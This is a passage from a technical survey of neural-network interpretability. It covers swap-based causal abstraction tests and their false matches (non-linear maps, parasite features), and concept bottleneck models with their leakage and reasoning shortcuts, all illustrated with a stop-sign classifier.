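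| Base | Source | Variable swapped | Red and octagonal (intended) | Red alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | Blue circle | red | other | other |
| Grey octagon | Red circle | red | stop sign | stop sign |
| Blue circle | Red octagon | red | other | stop sign |
| Red octagon | Red circle | octagonal | other | stop sign |

The last two swaps distinguish the intended rule from a rule that uses only colour.

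The test requires knowing which part of the layer holds the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which this is easy. It uses a task with which psychologists study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In the paper's hand-built network, two units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) from the numbers that stand for the first two objects. If the numbers are 3 and 3, both units are at 0, and if they are 5 and 3, the units are at 2 and 0. The units are equal only if the objects match, so together they hold the variable "first pair matches".

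But trained networks tend to spread each variable over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to each variable and leave the rest for everything else. To swap "red", they replace the base's "red" coordinates with the source's and convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹.

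The usual way to find φ is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and three co-authors published in 2024. Researchers first decide how many coordinates to assign to each variable. They then generate many swaps, calculate the algorithm's output for each, and adjust φ, but not the network's weights, until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The success rate, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the two outputs agree. Guessing between two possible answers gives an accuracy of about 50%.

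For a network trained on the task with two pairs, this method found a good match with the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Treating groups of units as variables had not worked, but rotating the layer's space did. However, the search rewards only the right output after a swap and does not directly check whether the "red" coordinates contain information about red.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

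Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it if φ can be any invertible function.

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of digital images, because there are only finitely many with a given number of pixels.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
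3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Even a minute difference between the activations is enough to meet the second assumption, so it can hold for networks that discard information, such as the SqueezeNet that lost most of the background colour during training. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision.

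To illustrate the proof, suppose a classifier detects only the word STOP, and there are only two possible inputs. Sign A is a red octagon with the word, and sign B is a blue circle without it. The classifier is always right about both. The map has three coordinates, for "red", "octagonal" and the rest, and it translates A's activations into (1, 1, 1) and B's into (2, 2, 2). Any one coordinate is enough to identify the sign, so the first one shows whether it is red.

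A swap can produce six mixtures, such as (2, 1, 1), that neither sign produces by itself. The classifier does not determine which activations a mixture stands for, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already taken.

| "Red" from | "Octagonal" from | Rest from | Answer under the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | other |
| A | B | A | other |
| B | B | A | other |
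| A | B | B | other |
| B | A | B | other |
| A | A | B | stop sign |

The map translates each of the first five mixtures into activations the classifier labels "other", and the sixth into activations it labels "stop sign". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The classifier then passes every swap test for the rule "red and octagonal", although it uses neither colour nor shape. With a different map, it would also pass every test for "red alone".

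The full proof extends this construction to any number of inputs and layers. The inputs and their mixtures can be numbered, but each answer has a continuous region of activations that produce it, and that region contains more points than can be numbered. There is therefore always an unused activation for the map to assign, so the map in effect contains a table of the algorithm's answers.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. Their theorem proves only that such a map exists. Ordinary training might never find one, and a map it did find might fail on new inputs, so they ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

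### Untrained networks that pass

The first experiments used the task with two pairs of objects and a network that had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. The researchers compared linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the layer's space, with a non-linear map built from a reversible neural network. With linear maps, the success rate for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had already combined the two comparisons by then. With the non-linear map, success was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer indicated where the network combines the comparisons.

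They then repeated the search on a network with random weights, which had not learned to compare anything. With the most complex map, the best of five runs still had a success rate above 80%.

One algorithm did not match under any map tested. It keeps an exact copy of the first object and does all the comparing in a single later step. Its success rate stayed at about 50%, although the theorem implies that a suitable map should exist if the network meets the assumptions. The map was probably not complex enough. When the researchers trained it on 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55% of the training swaps right. The network still held information about individual objects, but in tiny differences between activations. The two most similar inputs in a large sample were about 0.085 apart, while the closest activations in the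 third layer were about 0.0003 apart.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other person. The researchers swapped this variable in a middle layer, using half of the layer's coordinates.

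Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the success rate was 100% in untrained models of every size. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, so the untrained models still could not do the task. They succeeded only when the map changed their activations, which means the map was supplying the solution. The way the map trained fits this interpretation. With the smallest untrained model, the map made no progress for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly succeeded, as if it were learning the task itself.

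Linear maps gave a more plausible result. In the largest model, their success rate rose during training and approached 100% only at the end, roughly following the model's performance, which began to improve around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps were not completely reliable, though, since their success rate sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task. Comparing these two rates is a useful check for any swap test, because a map that performs better than the network is probably solving part of the task itself.

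The results were more encouraging when the researchers tested the maps on new names. In the main experiment, the training and test data had no sentences in common, but they used the same names. With different names in the test data, none of the maps worked on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. So the map for the untrained model had apparently learned something about particular names, while the map for the trained model used something more general.

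Sutter and colleagues conclude that swap tests need an assumption about how networks encode information. If φ must be linear, the theorem no longer applies, but the search may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. If φ can be non-linear, researchers have no principled way to decide how complex it can be. Researchers who train probes face the same dilemma, which is why Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. It is uncertain how often the restriction to linear maps would hide a real variable. Researchers have found non-linear encodings in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of none in a large pretrained language model.

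### What this means for invertible interpretation networks

The way Esser and colleagues trained their translation T rules out the trick in the proof, even though T is also a flexible, non-linear, invertible map whose factors the theorem might seem to make meaningless. T's loss does not include the network's outputs, so training can't arrange the mixtures to produce the answers that a particular rule predicts. If auditors swap the colour factor of two signs and the classifier's answer changes as the rule predicts, they have tested a prediction that T was not trained to fulfil.

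The loss also treats the factors as independent, so a mixture of typical values from two images should still map back to fairly ordinary activations, whereas the map in the proof can send such a mixture anywhere.

Part of the problem carries over, because T can still turn a faint trace of a concept into a neat factor, and it still doesn't reliably translate mixtures missing from the training images, such as a blue octagon. Auditors could also fit T to the outputs by accident, even if no training run uses them. This happens if they train 20 versions of T with different seeds and factor sizes and report the one whose swaps best match the intended rule.

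### False matches with linear maps

Restricting φ to linear functions prevents it from storing a table of answers. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches, through a much simpler mechanism.

Suppose a layer of a language model has two coordinates. The first encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with −3 for masculine and 3 for feminine. The second encodes whether the subject is singular (negative) or plural (positive). Only the second affects whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The base sentence is about a man and produces the activations (−3, −1). The source sentence is about a woman and produces (3, −1). Both subjects are singular, so the model continues both sentences with "is".

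Now suppose the map rotates the space so that its first axis lies at 45 degrees, halfway between gender and number. A position on this axis is (gender + number)/√2. For the base it is −4/√2, and for the source it is 2/√2. Replacing the first value with the second moves the base by 6/√2 along the axis, which adds 3 to each of the original coordinates:

(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The number coordinate is now positive, so the model uses "are" to continue the sentence about a man. A swap in the other direction gives (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. Someone who looked only at these swaps would conclude that the model gives women plural verbs, although it doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

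The false variable combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. The same thing could happen in a traffic-sign network that recognises stop signs by their lettering alone. If the layer also encodes colour, an axis halfway between colour and lettering could make the network appear to rely on red.

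A rotation works only if the first direction separates the inputs widely enough. In the example, the two sentences are 6 apart in gender, and the swap moves the number coordinate by half of that, the most any angle in this plane allows. If the sentences were only 1 apart, at (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1), the swap would give (0, −0.5) and the verb would stay singular.

General linear maps don't have this limit, because they can read from one direction and write to another with any amount of amplification. For any invertible linear map with one coordinate assigned to the variable, the result of a swap is

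new activations = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction that it changes. The only constraint is r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), the swap moves (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, 2), and the verb becomes plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create such a false match if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, compared with the spread within each group, and some direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

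### Verbs and carried digits

To test whether this happens in real models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies a general linear function to two of the coordinates, one of which holds the proposed variable.

Their first task was the false rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine ones take plural verbs. They trained the map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others, using a version of Pythia with a billion weights. The swaps had a strong effect in many layers, and the effect also appeared in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other by about 17, compared with about 8 for a pure rotation. In GPT2-Medium, both kinds of map gave a factor of about 12, so a pure rotation was not a safeguard. For genuine subject-verb agreement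 in Pythia, the factor was about 74.

The second task tested a rule that, unlike the first, was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The hypothesis, from an earlier benchmark, was that the language model Llama 3.1 8B also has a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing the variable's value in "27 + 64" with its value from "18 + 11", where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find this variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible maps, which had high accuracy on new sums.

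Three further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite. In the first, the researchers moved the activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carried 1 lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other diagonal. By contrast, for genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

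In the second test, they removed both dimensions from the layer. Llama's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so the map's dimensions may have mattered slightly. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove a part was unused.

In the third and most persuasive test, the researchers trained new maps that used the carried 1 to change the answer by some number other than 10. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition would add 7 to the answer because of a carried 1. Since the search succeeds for rules that are certainly false, its success with the plausible rule is weak evidence that Llama uses that rule. Llama might still have a variable for carrying, encoded in a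 form that these maps cannot find.

This test works like a control task and would be easy to adapt to the stop-sign classifier. Auditors could search for a map that makes the network appear to classify signs by something irrelevant, such as whether the photograph has trees in the background. If they find one, they should not rely on an equally good result for "red and octagonal".

### Illusion or mechanism?

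In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described a related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. In their version, one direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. A second, dormant direction could affect the output but does not normally vary between inputs. A swap along an axis between the two directions activates the dormant one, so the output changes through a path the network does not normally use.

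Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't wrong just because it relies partly on a direction that has no effect. For example, an earlier layer might record number along the direction (1, 1), while later layers read only the second coordinate. A swap along (1, 1) also changes the first coordinate, which the later layers ignore, but it follows the real mechanism because the network itself records number along (1, 1). They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation.

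In the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite does not need a dormant direction. Number varies in ordinary sentences and controls the verb, and the error is in connecting it to gender, so the reply about ignored directions is not enough to resolve the problem. However, they define causal independence between directions only informally. Gender and number are clearly separate in this task, but carrying and the tens digit are related in any correct addition, so the addition case depends more on the three further tests.

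Another objection is that the search may not have a single right answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. Some of these multiple matches are harmless. For example, an algorithm that first compares only the left pair of objects, and then does everything else in one step, is a less detailed version of the algorithm that compares both pairs separately, so the same network can match both without contradiction.

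Geiger and colleagues give an example that is harder to accept, in which two circuits each take two pairs of objects. The first circuit calculates whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The second circuit calculates D₁, which is the same as B₁, but it calculates the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects and outputs it without using D₁. An invertible map can keep D₁ and replace D₂ with a new variable that is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal. This variable always equals B₂, so under the map the second circuit looks exactly like the first.

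Suppose both pairs match, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1, as are the translated variables. Replacing the first translated variable with 0 gives (0, 1), which translates back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0. The output changes to 0, as the first circuit predicts, but only because the map also changed D₂. Changing D₁ alone would have had no effect. A rule like "red and octagonal" could match a traffic-sign network in the same way, even if the network calculated its answer without combining the two concepts.

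### Should generalisation decide?

Geiger and colleagues still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to carry out a computation. They hold that any such claim is relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the right class depends on the purpose of the explanation. They also hold that part of a system represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong about the property. The gender direction carries information about gender, but the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. Swap tests are supposed to show that a model uses the information, but parasite features show that these tests can fail to do so.

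The authors argue that the most productive way to approach these questions is through generalisation and prediction. An explanation would then be judged by how well it predicts what the network does in cases that weren't used to find the map. The experiment with new names supports this idea, because the map for the untrained language model failed on them while the maps for the trained one still worked. An auditor of the stop-sign classifier could likewise find a map using some colours and shapes and test it on others.

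But testing on new examples does not expose every parasite. In another experiment from the 2026 paper, Llama classified short reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the review was about entertainment or food, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. The false rule generalised because, with the new words, the model still distinguished entertainment from food and another direction still controlled its answer.

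## Concept bottleneck models: networks built to decide through named concepts

Searching a trained network for a variable, such as the carried 1 in addition, is risky because a flexible search can find variables that the network doesn't use. Developers can avoid the search by deciding before training where the network will represent each concept. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept on a named list, then calculates its answer from those scores alone. Auditors can inspect how the network combines the scores, but they still have to check whether the score called "red" measures redness.

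### Concepts first, then the answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept scores. The layers up to and including that one form the concept stage, g, and the later layers form the decision stage, f. The answer for an image x is f(g(x)).

They trained the two stages in three ways.

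- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both learn together by minimising the answer's loss plus λ times the concepts' loss. With λ at zero, this gives an ordinary network.

One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The concept labels for the birds were noisy, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same concepts, chosen by majority vote. In the table, the X-ray error is the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance from the correct grade.

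| Training | X-ray error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not harm X-ray grading, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on birds. For the ordinary network, the last column gives the error of linear probes applied after training. The concepts were much easier to read from the network trained on them.

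A person can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change its score and have the decision stage recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels. Correcting two concepts lowered the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model improved most when they corrected all ten concepts, because its decision stage had learned from true labels. But a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when they corrected its concepts, so its scores were poorly aligned with them.

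In another test, they pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to one background than a species is. Still, about 7% of the concept predictions were wrong, twice the rate on the original photographs.

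### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a module that replaces a batch normalisation step and gives each concept its own axis in a layer, without forcing the network's decision through those concepts. The module first "whitens" the layer's activations, transforming them so that every axis has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. Rotating whitened activations preserves these properties, so the module can use the rotation that gives images of each concept the highest average activation on that concept's axis.

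Suppose that, after whitening, images of red things average (0.6, 0.8) and images of octagons average (−0.8, 0.6). If the new axes point in these two directions, the averages become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both axes can line up exactly with the averages only because the averages are at right angles. If most of the octagons were red stop signs, the averages would be closer together, and perpendicular axes could not match both.

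The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals after one more pass through the training data. The axes also showed how a concept develops with depth. In an early layer, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis showed white or silver objects on blue backgrounds. An axis is therefore labeled with the concept the researchers chose, but the layer may only be able to represent a rough substitute for it. The rest of the network can also use unlabeled axes, so concept whitening does not guarantee that the answer follows from the named concepts.

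### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Concept labels are yes or no, but most bottleneck models pass on a score between 0 and 1. The exact score can carry information that the concept's name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model that has to recognise stop signs using only the concept "red" could give stop signs a score of 0.9 and other red objects 0.8, so that the score also encodes whether the object is a stop sign.

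| Sign | Red? | Score for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | yes | 0.93 |
| No-entry sign | yes | 0.83 |
| Blue sign | no | 0.10 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels redness correctly every time. If the decision stage answers "stop sign" whenever the redness score exceeds 0.88, its answers are also right every time, although redness alone can't separate the two red signs. A score of 0.83 in effect means "red, but not a stop sign". If a person confirms that the no-entry sign is red by changing its score to 1, the model calls it a stop sign. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male".

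*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this with the concepts-task leakage score, which later work writes as

CTL = max(0, [I(score, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer))

H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of it the score or the true concept removes. If a quarter of the signs are stop signs, a quarter are no-entry signs and half are blue, knowing whether a sign is red removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether it is a stop sign. The soft score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The measure compares only amounts, so it would miss a score that replaced redness with something equally informative about the answer.

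Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the grade from the concept's true label gave an error of 0.80. The independent model's error was 0.79 and the sequential model's was 0.75. The joint model's error was only 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so its one score must have contained far more information than the concept.

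Joint training rewards leakage directly, but leakage can also occur without it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept stage to detect handwritten fours and fives using only images of other digits, so the correct label was always "no". A decision stage trained afterwards on the soft scores told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% possible from the true labels. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it preserves some differences between the other digits.

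A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but a jointly trained model had scores for only two of them. If the true labels for those two agree, the answer is certain. If they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Predicting from these labels alone gives an AUC of 0.875, because a quarter of the comparisons between "yes" and "no" cases are ties, which count half. The model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores partly predicted the missing concept.

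Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage after concept whitening. In a network trained on digits, they could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, x and x² are uncorrelated, but x determines x².

### Does the score respond to the right part of the image?

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the pixels that most affected each concept score in the bird models. In the heatmaps, the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the legs. They caution that heatmap methods may be unsuited to these models. But the result is plausible, because all birds of a species had the same concept labels. A network could learn to recognise the species from any part of the bird and then give the leg colour listed for that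 species.

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the original type of bottleneck model and five newer ones. They measured the percentage of a heatmap's total positive value that falls inside the outline of the right part. Most models predicted at least 95% of the concepts correctly, yet the scores were typically around 40% for birds, 16% for PartImageNet (objects with labelled parts) and 5% for Pascal-Part, whose parts are often small.

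These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 5% for a part that covers 5% of the image. The scores also depend on how the heatmaps are made. The bird models scored 22–29% with one method and 53–68% with another. On Pascal-Part, all three methods gave scores below 10%.

Alshami and colleagues ran a more direct test by using artificial pictures of birds in which one attribute replaces another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly dropped the old one in 50–61%. They had apparently memorised which attributes go together in each species. A traffic-sign model that had learned "red" and "octagonal" only from real roads could fail in the same way on a blue stop sign.

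Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, offer an audit that works for any system with concept scores. It divides an image into small regions, hides different combinations of them, and records how each score changes. A simpler model then learns to predict the changes from the hidden regions, which identifies the regions that matter. The audit covers five properties:

- whether the important regions are medically relevant;
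- how well the simpler model predicts the changes;
- whether hiding more of the relevant evidence changes the score more;
- whether the explanation survives adding a date or logo to the image;
- whether repeated runs agree.

Mollapour and colleagues tried the audit on retina photographs with a segmentation model and a vision-language model. For the segmentation model, the simpler model explained 85% of the variation in the score changes, and the important regions were more often the right ones than for the vision-language model. The vision-language model's score for blood vessels responded more faithfully when the vessels were hidden, and its explanations were more stable under some additions. The 85% measures how predictable the scores are, so a score that consistently responded to the wrong region could also reach it. They have not yet shown how the audit performs on a trained bottleneck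 model.

### Limiting leakage

The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the decision stage. Alshami and colleagues compared these "hard" models with soft ones and found almost no leakage in the hard models. The table shows how often each kind gave the right answer.

| Dataset | Hard | Soft | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
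| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a model given the true concept labels reaches only about 12% accuracy. The soft models scored around 60 points higher, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the labels do not contain. The hard models' low accuracy is less misleading because it shows that the list of concepts is too short. Rounding does not fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together preserve a lot of information about an image.

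Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead penalize any information in a concept's score beyond the concept itself. In the tests by Alshami and colleagues, this model had the highest accuracy on birds, at 74%, but got only 72% of the concepts right, compared with 95–96% for the others. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compared ten designs on six criteria, including leakage and robustness, and found none that met them all. They also describe attacks that alter an image to change the concepts a model predicts without changing its answer.

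### Right answers from inverted concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive. If developers already know the rule that links concepts to answers, they can write it into the decision stage and train the concept stage using only the final answers. But the network can then learn the wrong concepts even if it gets every answer right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses these failures, called reasoning shortcuts.

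Suppose the rule is "exactly one of A and B", and the model inverts both concepts.

| True A, B | Right answer | Predicted A, B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 | no |

A network can give the right answers while getting every concept wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were the same or different. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. More data of this kind would not help, because both ways of reading the digits fit it perfectly.

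A model could also apply the intended stop-sign rule, "red and octagonal", with the two concepts swapped, using the score called "red" for the shape and the one called "octagonal" for the colour. Its answers would stay the same because the rule requires both. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Confusing the two never changes the car's decision. But if someone reused the same detectors in an ambulance that may pass red lights, it might drive on when a pedestrian was in the way.

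### What rules out a shortcut

Let β be the rule and c the true concepts. A shortcut is a function α that changes some of the concepts but satisfies

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every combination c that occurs in the data. In the example with A and B, each of the four combinations shares its answer with one other, so α has two choices for each. That makes 2⁴ = 16 functions, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately with the same detector, only the inversion remains. One correctly learned label, such as "this is a 1", then rules it out.

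In general, concept labels remove a shortcut only if the labelled examples include one that the shortcut gets wrong. If a model had swapped colour and shape, labelling "red" only on red octagons would not expose the error, because both concepts are present. The labelled examples must include a red circle or a blue octagon.

Extra tasks help if they have different answers for combinations that have the same answer in the original task. Adding the question "are A and B both present?" rules out the inversion, because (0, 0) would become (1, 1) and change the answer from "no" to "yes". If the answers to all the tasks together identify every combination uniquely, no shortcut is possible on the combinations in the data, though shortcuts remain possible on combinations missing from it.

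Sometimes new examples of the same task are enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose a model reads the digits 0 to 3 and learns only from the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5. It can swap 0 with 1, swap 2 with 3, or do both, and still get these sums right. Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 rules out all three shortcuts, because they would give 3, 3 and 4. The new example works by connecting two groups of digits that had never appeared in the same sum. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes how such connections help, but also shows that they aren't always sufficient. If sums start again from zero after reaching a limit, as on a clock, some shortcuts can survive even when all the digits are connected.

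*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes labelling one image per digit as an anchor. Nine ordered pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), add up to 10, so a model learning digits from their sums could read every such pair as (8, 2). The anchors favour the pair whose labelled images look most like the input. This should work best when all examples of a concept look similar, which is more likely for digits than for pedestrians.

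Concepts are harder to verify when the network also learns the rule that turns them into answers. The network can rename its concepts in any reversible way and learn a rule that undoes the renaming, so correct answers alone can't show that the names are right. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which training identifies both the concepts and the rule. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

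*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) recommends that developers who can't remove a shortcut at least make the model uncertain about the affected concepts. Many models can't express this uncertainty, because they calculate a separate probability for each concept. If two binary concepts each have a probability of 0.5, each of their four combinations has a probability of 0.25, and the model can only guess the answer. Van Krieken and colleagues instead trained a model that gives each combination its own probability. For two different digits, it assigned a probability of 0.5 to both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it gave the right answer while expressing uncertainty about which digit was which.

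### The case for concepts that people can correct

Defenders of these models can reply that imperfect concepts can still be useful. A doctor may not care whether a concept's score contains extra information, as long as correcting the score improves the diagnosis.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of robots divided into two types by a known rule. An ordinary network was 88% accurate. A bottleneck model that used the rule's own concepts was 84.5% accurate at first and 92.0% accurate when the researchers corrected every concept. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept only 80% of the time, accuracy rose to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert corrected all of them.

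The benefit depended on having the right concepts and labels. When the list omitted some types of feet, the fully corrected model reached 85.7% accuracy, less than the ordinary network. When a vision-language model had supplied the concept labels for training, entering the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the model's soft scores with its own yes-or-no answers caused a similar drop, although it changed none of the model's concept predictions. The decision stage relied on the exact scores, as it did with the no-entry sign.

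In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied 705 people who classified emails or sparrows. People judging whether emails were fraudulent were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both tasks, concepts helped when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and used the option to change them.

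Bottleneck models can also save work by passing uncertain cases to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues had networks check completed Sudoku boards, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The networks had to abstain often enough to keep their accuracy at 99%. An ordinary network could judge 2.6% of the boards, while a bottleneck model could judge 79.8%, probably because the bottleneck model learned to check each row, column and block separately. On blurrier images, each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards the model could judge fell to 58.8%. Small errors add up when a rule needs many concepts. If each of 27 detectors independently makes a mistake on 1% of boards, 24% of boards contain at least one mistake. At a 3% error rate, 56% do.

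## Checking rules stated in concepts

Developers have to build a concept bottleneck into a network before training. If the network already exists, they can attach detectors for "red" and "octagonal" to its hidden layers, as Net2Vec does, without changing the network. They can then check whether the detectors' outputs and the network's answer together satisfy a rule.

### Why engineers want rules about concepts

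Carmakers develop safety-related software from written requirements. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the software part of its standard ISO 26262 covers specifying safety requirements, designing the software, and verifying and testing it. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. But a neural network can misread a sign even when the program has no fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers risks from AI outputs that are not good enough. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO says it does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks, so developers still have to work out how to show that a network has a given property.

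The rule "If a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" is easy for engineers to write and review. It is much harder to give to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a rule holds for a whole range of inputs, because the verifier needs a formula over the network's inputs. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, those inputs are 12,288 numbers. A formula for "octagonal" would have to cover octagons of every size, position and angle, in any light, including those partly hidden by branches.

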